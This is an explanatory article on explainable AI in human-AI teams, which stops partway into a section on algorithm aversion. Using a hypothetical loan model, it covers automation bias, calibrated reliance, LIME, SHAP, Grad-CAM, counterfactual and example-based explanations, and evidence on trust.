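# Explainable AI as a support for human-AI teams

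## What are explanations supposed to do for a person working with an AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods that show people how an AI system's input led to its output. Most are for models that nobody can read directly, such as neural networks with millions of learned numbers. Doctors, lenders and military analysts now take advice from such models, and the usual argument for XAI is that people use advice better when they can see the reasons for it.

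A loan officer using a model might see only its recommendation to refuse an application and a risk score. Another version of the software might also show which facts weighed most, such as a missed card payment and only four months with the current employer. If the file shows that the applicant has worked at the firm for nine years and that it changed owners four months ago, an officer who sees these reasons can tell that the recommendation rests partly on a misleading record and override it. An officer who sees only the score would not know which facts to check. But the reasons could also make an officer less careful, because a missed payment and a short job history sound like good grounds for refusal. An officer who finds them convincing may stop reading the file sooner than one who sees only a score.

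### Deciding, overseeing and auditing

The officer and the model form a human-AI team, meaning a person and an AI system working on one task, most often with the AI advising and the person deciding. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the term in much this way, for a person who draws on an AI's output and remains accountable for the final decision. Some researchers use "team" more strictly. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI as a teammate when it can fill an independent role. In its experiment, the participant moved the cables of a simulated computer network while the AI agent configured the devices.

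The loan officer is also a human in the loop, meaning someone who must approve, or can change, an AI output before it takes effect. But people who work with AI systems may have quite different jobs, and an explanation that helps one may be useless to another.

A loan officer deciding a single case with advice from an AI has the file and a few minutes, and needs to know whether to follow its recommendation in that case.

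By contrast, a supervisor who oversees a stream of AI decisions needs help finding the ones that are likely to be wrong. If the bank lets the model decide on small loan applications by itself, the supervisor may have to answer for several hundred decisions a day but have time to read only a dozen. An explanation attached to every decision is of little use to someone who will not open most of them.

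An auditor examines the model itself, for instance to learn whether it treats applicants from some districts more harshly than others. The reasons for one refusal reveal little about that. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes local explanations of one output from global explanations of the whole model, and an auditor mostly needs the global kind. The report also cites the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of why people object to algorithmic decisions: the algorithm may be secret, too complex to follow, unreasonable in its results, or unjust. XAI helps most with complexity. Explaining an unjust rule clearly doesn't make it just, although it may help somebody to challenge it.

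### The chain from explanation to better decisions

The case for explainable AI is that an explanation gives a person some understanding of the model, which lets them rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. This is supposed to lead to better decisions and oversight.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave this argument its best-known form. It drew up a programme on explainable AI in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a site devoted to the programme's tools. The agency's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, presents explanation as essential if soldiers are to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their machine partners. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha say that an explainable system should give its rationale,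 describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future, which goes well beyond giving reasons for one output.

The programme targeted two kinds of user. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large amounts of data and often raises false alarms. The analyst has to decide which items to report and which to pursue. An operator sends autonomous systems on missions, reviews their explanations afterwards, and decides which tasks to delegate next time.

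Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation works. A psychology team at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition therefore turned the chain into things an experimenter can measure. Users rate how clear and useful the explanation is. They answer questions that test their mental model (their working picture of how the system behaves), typically by predicting what the system will do next. The experimenter then measures how well they perform the task and whether they trust the system where it deserves trust. The framework also lists identifying and correcting the system's errors, which is most of a supervisor's job, but labels it "extra credit".

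The test plan compared versions of the same system that gave full, partial or no explanations, and added a standard system that could not explain itself. The standard system mattered because Gunning and Aha found that the most accurate techniques were often the hardest to explain. If developers weaken a model to make it explainable, users might benefit from the explanations but still be worse off than with the opaque original.

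Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study on matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular XAI methods believed that the highlights helped, and the explanations made them more confident, yet their decisions were statistically worse. Measuring only satisfaction would have made the explanations look successful. The task and the participants were stand-ins for the real ones, so the result may not apply to actual conferences. More explanation does not always increase trust, either. Hauptman and colleagues found that participants rated the AI agent that explained less as both more trustworthy and more competent. Although DARPA's chain ends in better task performance, later experiments have found that explanations add little accuracy on average.

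### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Psychologists and engineers had studied much the same problem for decades with autopilots, alarms and factory controls. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways the use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

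False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the event being detected is rare. If one check in a thousand involves a fault, an alarm that catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal checks will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. An operator who learns to ignore it will usually be right, but will miss the real faults.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two often go together, but a pilot may trust an autopilot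 and not have time to engage it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, while overtrust exceeds those capabilities and distrust falls short of them.

In their account, trust should be calibrated on average and also vary with the situation and the function. A loan officer might correctly judge that a model is right four times in five and still make poor decisions if it is nearly always right about salaried applicants but right only slightly more than half the time about the self-employed. If explanations of single outputs help at all, they should help most with telling such cases apart.

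Lee and See's advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend simplifying the automation where possible and showing how it works in terms that operators can follow. They also recommend showing its past performance, which is a simpler alternative to XAI because it doesn't require explaining the automation's inner workings. However, in one study they reviewed, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid when it included detailed pictures, whatever the quality of its advice.

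Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to death. Skitka measured it in an early laboratory study, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. In simulated flights, eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. Over 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to prompt them six times when it should have, and gave a wrong directive six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate.

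On the six events where the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, against 0.18 for students who had never had one. Skitka calls these omission errors. Commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive despite contrary information, were more frequent, with students following 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average. The aided group still got more events right overall, 88.67 against 83.68, because the aid was usually correct. Students estimated its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94% for both prompts and directives. A survey of their attitudes would have suggested that they distrusted the aid, even though they misused it by following wrong directives.

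### How reliance turns into accuracy

In research on AI advice, over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. They argue that trust ratings cannot replace such measurements, since a person may report high trust without having assessed the advice. Agreement rates are also inadequate, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate model will agree often and score well without being able to tell good advice from bad. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the measurements describe trained professionals less well.

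A short formula keeps the two kinds of error apart. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *r* the share of its correct advice that the person follows. Let *c* be error recovery: the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the person still reaches the right answer. Then

**Team accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c**

The AI alone would score *a*. The team beats the AI only if (1 − a) × c exceeds a × (1 − r), where *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects and *r* is the share of its correct answers that the person keeps. In other words, the person must correct more answers than they spoil.

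Suppose the bank's model is right on 800 of 1,000 applications, or 80% (the figures are invented). An officer who follows 90% of the correct advice and corrects half of the model's errors gets 720 + 100 = 820 right, or 82%. The bank then adds explanations that the officer finds persuasive. The officer now follows 95% of the correct advice but corrects only 10% of the errors, and gets 760 + 20 = 780 right, or 78%, which is worse than the model alone. If the decisions are yes-or-no, the officer's agreement with the model has risen from 82% to 94%, so a manager who tracked agreement would conclude that the explanations had worked.

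The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the model is 80% accurate, an officer who rejects one correct recommendation in ten must correct more than 40% of the model's errors to improve on its accuracy. If the model is 95% accurate, the same officer rejects 95 correct recommendations in every 1,000 cases, while the model makes only 50 errors, so the officer cannot beat the model even by correcting every one. A supervisor who reads a random one in twenty of a stream of decisions will catch about 5% of the errors at best, however good the explanations are.

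The same formula can be applied to Skitka's averages. The aid was right on 88 events in 100. The students responded correctly to 94% of those and to 47% of the 12 on which it failed. Per 100 events, they corrected 5.64 of the aid's failures and got 4.97 events wrong that the aid had right, so they scored about two thirds of an event higher than if they had always followed the aid. Skitka did not test that comparison, and the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

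One measure of success is complementary performance, which means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If a loan officer working alone would be right 85% of the time, a team that is right 82% of the time does worse than the officer, even if it does better than the model. Ferrario and colleagues point out other limits of this measure. Two poor judges can be complementary and still perform poorly together, overall performance can improve while it gets worse for one group of applicants, and the improvement may take more time than it is worth. Complementary performance can also be measured only once the correct answers are known. A bank learns whether the loans it grants are repaid, but it seldom learns what would have happened with the ones it refused. For that reason, most of what researchers know about reliance comes from experiments on tasks with known answers.

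## How do XAI methods link an input to an output?

Developers can give people the reasons for a model's output in two ways. They can build an interpretable model, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree, which is simple enough that people can read the reasons directly from it. Or they can use an opaque model, which nobody can read, and compute a post-hoc explanation for its outputs afterwards. A post-hoc explanation summarises part of what the model does, and different methods summarise different parts.

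### Models that people can read directly

A bank could use a scorecard that adds two points for missed payments in the past year and one for a low income, and refuse anyone who scores three. An officer could work out the score by hand and see at once which lines led to a refusal and what would have avoided it. A small decision tree, which reaches a decision through a few yes-or-no questions, is just as easy to follow. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, note that a person can read the whole tree as a description of the model, follow the path behind one decision, or try another branch to see what would have changed it.

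Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that models for such decisions should be interpretable from the start. She offers no single definition of "interpretable" because its meaning depends on the field. For data in tables, an interpretable model often uses few features or rules, since people can keep only about seven things in mind. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about equally well. Long forms also make errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

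Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and points out that DARPA's chart of the trade-off was not based on data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it revealed problems in the data that the team could then correct.

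Her evidence is strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as income or age in loan applications. She accepts that in image recognition, neural networks perform much better and interpretability is harder even to define. One approach for such tasks is the concept bottleneck model, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes as predicting concepts that people understand as an intermediate step. A network might first predict "striped" and "four-legged", then use those to predict "zebra".

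Liao and Varshney agree that interpretable models can match opaque ones on well-structured data. But opaque models may still do better on a particular dataset, take less work to prepare, or be available ready-made. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a proposal by Rudin that anyone deploying an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives should have to prove that no interpretable model was similarly accurate. Convenience would not be a good enough reason, and few organisations, if any, could then use opaque models for such decisions.

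A model can have a simple form and still be hard for people to understand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) observe in *Why Should I Trust You?* that most users cannot understand even a weighted sum if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

### One decision or the whole model

Explaining an opaque model requires some approximation, whether the explanation is local (one output) or global (the whole model). One global method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small decision tree to reproduce the opaque model's outputs and then reads the tree. Another is permutation importance, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also covers. The developer shuffles one column of the data, such as the incomes of all applicants, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes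 as one feature varies, but it leaves out interactions between features.

Global explanations can be a poor guide to single cases. A bank's model may depend heavily on missed payments overall and still refuse an applicant who has never missed one. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore proposed explaining a few representative cases to learn about the whole model, and used an algorithm to choose cases that do not repeat each other.

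People also want to know different things about the same decision. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and drew up a bank of questions that users might ask. According to Liao and Varshney, the bank has more than 50 questions in nine categories. Users may want to know why the model gave this output, why it did not give another, or what they would have to change to get a different one. They may also ask how accurate the model is and what data it learned from. An explanation of a single output cannot answer those last two questions.

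### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

A hypothetical loan application shows how the local methods differ. A bank's model estimates the risk of default from income and missed payments, and the bank refuses any applicant with a risk of 0.50 or more. The reference values are an average income and no missed payments, which give a risk of 0.20. Low income alone raises the risk to 0.30, and missed payments alone raise it to 0.40. This applicant has both a low income and missed payments. The model estimates a risk of 0.70, so the bank refuses the loan.

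The two problems add 0.10 and 0.20 to the risk separately, but 0.50 together. The extra 0.20 comes from their combination, and there is no obviously correct way to divide it between them.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), which approximate an opaque model with a simple one near a single case. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME can explain any model, because it only needs to send inputs to the model and collect the outputs. It works as follows:

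1. Describe the case as a set of parts that a person would recognise and that software can switch off. In a text these may be words, and in an image they may be patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the case by switching off parts at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the outputs. The weights in the sum are the explanation.

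The formal objective is to find the simple model *g* that minimises

**L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)**

Here *f* is the opaque model and *x* is the case. The term L measures how badly *g* reproduces the outputs of *f* near *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues calculate L by squaring the difference between *f* and *g* on each altered copy *z*, multiplying it by the closeness weight πₓ(z), and adding up the results. The closeness weight is

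**πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)**

where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The setting σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and therefore how large an area counts as "near". Ribeiro and colleagues use Ω to limit the number of parts in the explanation. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation shows sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

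The loan case has only two parts to switch off, so there are four possible versions. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum is

**risk = 0.15 + 0.20 (if low income) + 0.30 (if missed payments)**

This sum gives 0.65 for the applicant, while the model gives 0.70. It is off by 0.05 for each of the other three versions too, because a simple sum cannot express the extra risk from having both problems.

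LIME would normally give more weight to versions close to the applicant. If a version's weight halves for every feature that differs, the share for income rises to about 0.23 and the share for missed payments to about 0.33, and the sum gives about 0.68 for the applicant. The explanation changes even though the model and the applicant are the same, so an officer comparing two LIME explanations would need to know that both used the same settings.

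Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. First, the parts of an input cannot explain every behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches of the image on and off will not reveal that the colour was the reason. Second, a model may be so irregular, even close to the case, that no simple sum fits it well. The software can measure the fit on the altered copies and report it to the user. Speed was also an issue in 2016. Explaining a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

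### Shapley values and SHAP

Like LIME, Shapley values are a form of feature attribution, which explains one output by giving each feature a share of the credit for it. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. For a model, the calculation starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. That change may depend on the order in which features are added, so a feature's share is its average change over all possible orders.

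In the loan case, the two factors can be added in either order. If low income comes first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, and missed payments then raise it to 0.70. If missed payments come first, they raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.40, and low income then raises it to 0.70. Low income therefore adds 0.10 in the first order and 0.30 in the second, an average of 0.20. Missed payments add 0.40 and 0.20, an average of 0.30. These averages sum to 0.50, the difference between the applicant's risk and the reference risk.

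The general formula for the share φᵢ of feature *i* is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and *n* is the total number of features. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in the output when feature *i* is added to S. The first bracket is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

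In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on this formula. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus a share for each feature. Among explanations of this form, only those that use Shapley values as the shares satisfy three conditions. First, the starting value and the shares must add up to the model's output, a property called local accuracy or additivity. Second, absent features must get no share. Third, if the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's share must not fall.

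Lundberg and Lee also found that a regression like LIME's can produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their version, Kernel SHAP, puts infinite weight on the version with no features and the version with all of them, which forces the explanation to match the model exactly at both. In the loan case, LIME with equal weights happens to produce the same shares as SHAP, but the two explanations imply different risks:

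| Applicant | Model's risk | Risk from the equally weighted linear fit | Risk from adding Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features at reference values | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Low income only | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Missed payments only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Low income and missed payments | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The SHAP explanation is exact for the applicant but off by 0.10 for people with only one of the problems. An officer who subtracts the income share from the applicant's risk gets 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and may conclude that the bank would still refuse the applicant if they had an average income. But the model would give a risk of 0.40, and the bank would approve the loan. A Shapley share is an average over the orders in which features can be added, so it can differ from the effect of changing one feature.

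Exact calculation also requires much more computation as the number of features grows. Two features have four possible combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so SHAP software usually estimates each feature's share from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as an absent feature. Most models cannot run if the income is left blank. In the loan case, an absent feature takes its reference value, but SHAP averages over plausible values, such as those of past applicants. Suppose that 40% of past applicants had both a low income and missed payments, 40% had neither, 10% had only a low income, and 10% had only missed payments. The average risk is then 0.43, so the two shares must account for only 0.27 of the applicant's risk. If the software fills in a missing feature from all past applicants, low income gets 0.11 and missed payments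 get 0.16. If it uses only past applicants who match the known feature, the shares change to 0.125 and 0.145, even though the model and the refusal are the same.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compared these two ways of filling in missing features. They call the one that uses all past cases interventional and the one that uses only matching cases observational. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use body mass index, and the interventional method gave that feature no share. The observational method gave it a share because it is correlated with features that the model used. That would mislead someone who wants to know which features the model uses, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model that officially ignores race depends on features that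 stand in for it.

Chen and colleagues recommend the interventional version for applicants who have been refused a loan. They trained a model on real loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked the features behind each applicant's risk of default. Then they set the highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time, and recalculated the risk. The risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking. This test favors explanations that identify how to change the model's output, which is what a refused applicant cares about.

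### Heatmaps for images

An image has too many pixels to list a share for each, so feature attributions for images are usually shown as a heatmap, which colours the regions that mattered most. The simplest way to make one is to cover part of the image and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability that the network assigned to the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian dog with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

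This technique, called occlusion, is easy to understand, but the network has to run again for each position of the square, so a 30 by 30 grid takes 900 runs. The result can also depend on the square's size and colour, since covering something in grey is only one way to remove it.

Gradient methods are much faster. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) calculated the derivative of a label's score with respect to each pixel, which is how much the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that developers use to train it, gives the derivatives for all the pixels. The heatmap shows the size of the derivatives but not their sign, so a bright spot marks an influential pixel without showing whether making it lighter would raise or lower the score. The derivatives also describe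 only tiny changes. If a network's score has levelled off, a slight change to the dog's face may have almost no effect, even though covering the face would change the label.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, pointed out another weakness. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, pixel-level heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly the same. Their method, Grad-CAM, uses the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position. This layer contains many small grids, and each grid records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly the score for the chosen label depends on each grid, by averaging the derivatives over all its cells. It then adds the grids together using those averages as weights, and keeps only the positive values:

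**heatmap = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )**

Here Aᵏ is grid number *k*, αₖ is its weight, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the photograph, the heatmap for "cat" highlighted only the cat. The heatmap is coarse, however, because the grids in two common networks measured 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. It shows that the cat mattered, but not whether its ears or its stripes did. Selvaraju and colleagues also combined the heatmap with a pixel-level map to recover this detail.

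Even a sharp heatmap shows only where the important pixels are, not why they led the network to a particular label. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. She adds that researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct label, so readers don't notice the problem. Likewise, a radiologist who sees a bright patch over part of a lung can't tell whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its texture or a mark left by the scanner.

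### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation explains why a model did not give a different output by describing a small change to the input that would have produced one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have approved the loan if the income had been £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing anything about the inside of the model.

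Wachter and colleagues find such a change by searching for an altered input *x′* that minimises

**λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

The first part is small when the model's output for *x′* is close to the desired output *y′*. The second part is small when *x′* is close to the original input *x*. The search begins with a low value of λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target. The distance adds up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data:

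**d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ**

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values do not distort. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two features, and such explanations are easier to understand.

The choice of distance can strongly affect which features the search changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes to these inputs that would lead to an average prediction. They first used a distance that did not adjust for the scale of each feature. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so large changes to them counted as small, and the search proposed changing one student's grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. With the adjusted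 distance, the search changed the exam scores instead and left the grade averages as they were.

For both of the black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. The explanations for the white students never mentioned race, but this could not safely be taken to mean that the network ignored race, since the same network had made the predictions for all the students. A counterfactual shows one change that would have been enough to alter the prediction, and leaves out other features that also matter.

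In the loan case, returning either feature to its reference value reverses the refusal. With an average income the applicant's risk would be 0.40, and with no missed payments it would be 0.30. Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. The applicant may be able to earn more but cannot undo a missed payment, so the nearest change may not be the most useful. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

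Counterfactuals also depend on the bank's cutoff for refusing applicants, while the Shapley shares for the model's risk do not. If the bank refused anyone with a risk of 0.25 or more, the shares would still be 0.20 and 0.30, but the applicant would need both changes to be accepted.

### Example-based explanations

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases alongside the current one. The loan officer might see an earlier applicant who also had a low income and missed payments. *Comparables XAI* (2026) argues that many other explanations for data in tables are too technical for ordinary users, who must understand charts, numbers or logical rules to follow them. Comparing examples comes more naturally, but that doesn't mean people will make better decisions with them.

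The difficulty is deciding which cases count as similar. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) describes a basic version in which the software keeps a set of typical cases and returns one close to the current case. It might return the closest one, but a person can't check that without seeing the rest of the set. The software can instead count any case within a fixed distance as similar, which is easier to check for a single pair of cases.

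Two applicants who look alike to an officer may differ on the feature that most affects the model's prediction. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes a method that searches for past cases with the same predicted label in which similar features contributed to the prediction. When a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1, the method returned a training image of a 1 that resembled the 6. A person can compare the two images to see how the error may have occurred.

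The training example that shaped the model most may not be the one most similar to the input. Influence functions estimate how the model's output would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data, without retraining the model. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) explains that a positive score means the model would have been less confident in its output without the example, and a negative score means it would have been more confident. These scores are useful to a developer looking for bad training data, but a loan officer would probably find a comparable applicant more helpful.

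### Explaining the model and explaining the world

None of these methods shows that a feature causes the outcome in the world. If the applicant's income rose to the average, the model's predicted risk would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, but the applicant would not necessarily become more likely to repay. If an illness led to both the low income and the missed payments, recovering from it might matter more for repayment than either figure on the form. An applicant who reported a higher income without earning more would also get the lower score, but would be no better able to repay.

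*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Most attribution methods calculate associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases. Treating these associations as causal requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and the data satisfy even more rarely.

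Counterfactual explanations are especially easy to misread because they sound like advice. When Wachter and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts diabetes, one explanation stated that a woman would have a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. This describes how the score would change, not whether lowering her insulin level would protect her from diabetes. The method changes each feature as though it were independent of the rest, but a real change to a person's body could affect several of them. Wachter and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately, since accurate causal models are difficult to build and people can use counterfactuals to check for errors in their data without one. They compare the model to someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn, where the star sign explains the trust but is not evidence that the trust is deserved.

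Scientists sometimes use explanations of a model to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues tested this with real genetic data from leukaemia patients and a drug response they simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes were correct. Observational Shapley values identified more of the 40 than interventional ones did, because they spread credit among correlated genes instead of giving it only to those the model happened to use. With a real drug, a high-ranking gene would be a candidate for further experiments.

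These methods also do not show that the output is right. The formulas for LIME, Shapley values, heatmaps and counterfactuals do not include the true outcome. The applicant's shares add up to 0.50 whether or not the applicant would repay, and they would be the same if the missed payments on the applicant's record were someone else's, entered by mistake. Whether an explanation accurately describes the model is a separate question.

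An explanation can still help people notice a problem if they know something the model does not take into account. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist discussions and was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheist group. Anyone who reads English can see that the classifier would probably fail elsewhere, but only because they know what the words mean.

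Past cases are a partial exception, because they can include real outcomes. If an officer sees ten similar applicants and eight of them repaid, that is some evidence against a predicted risk of 0.70. The evidence is weak if the cases are few or the similarity is superficial. A bank that has always refused applicants with both a low income and missed payments has no such outcomes to show.

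## Do explanations make people more willing to use AI?

Willingness to use AI can mean several things. A loan officer may say on a questionnaire that they trust the bank's model or intend to use it, follow its recommendations in an experiment, or still consult it a year after the bank installed it. An explanation can affect one of these outcomes without affecting the others, and researchers have studied stated trust far more than continued use.

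### What people say about trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a statistically significant correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it (0.196 in their table, 0.194 in their text). They call the correlation moderate in the abstract, but on their own scale anything from 0.1 to 0.3 counts as weak. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences in trust.

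The results also vary a lot around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences, such as in their tasks or participants, rather than chance. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, these figures imply that most lie between about zero and 0.4. Explanations may therefore be almost unrelated to trust in some settings and moderately related to it in others.

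Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers published between 2017 and 2024 that mentioned both "explainability" and "trust". Of the 1,305 records they found, they kept the 90 studies that reported statistics such as sample sizes, correlations and the reliability of the measures. The search could miss studies that used "interpretability" instead of "explainability", and the filter probably favoured questionnaires, which routinely come with reliability statistics. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation, so the result mostly reflects what people say. A correlation also can't show that adding an explanation increases trust, because people who already like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly.

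Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations increase trust in AI. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next when trials are slow or expensive. Trust scores rose whether the explanations used rules, a visual display or ordinary language. However, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studied software agents that act on explicit beliefs, goals and plans, found that full explanations reduced trust compared with none. Contrastive explanations, which cover only why the agent chose one action over another, led to more trust than full ones, although participants did not consistently prefer them. The paper suggests that the full explanations may have been too long or complex. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user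 trust* (2019), explanations did not increase stated trust in any of the classifiers and reduced it in the most accurate one.

People may also care more about who made a system than about how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where researchers and residents created a digital platform that showed people their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the explanations of the data and calculations, but the explanations did not noticeably change whether they intended to use the platform. They trusted it largely because it was built by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

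### Why people abandon an algorithm that makes mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on it. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts alongside the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

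People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was better than they were. In the business-student task, its forecasts correlated at 0.53 with the true results, against 0.16 for the participants'. Across the five experiments, the 741 people who saw the results of both the model and a human were among the least likely to choose the model, although it did better than the human for 610 of them. Seeing the model's errors reduced confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a human's errors reduced confidence in the human in only one.

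*Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, a later series of experiments, found that the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error shrank or the human's grew.

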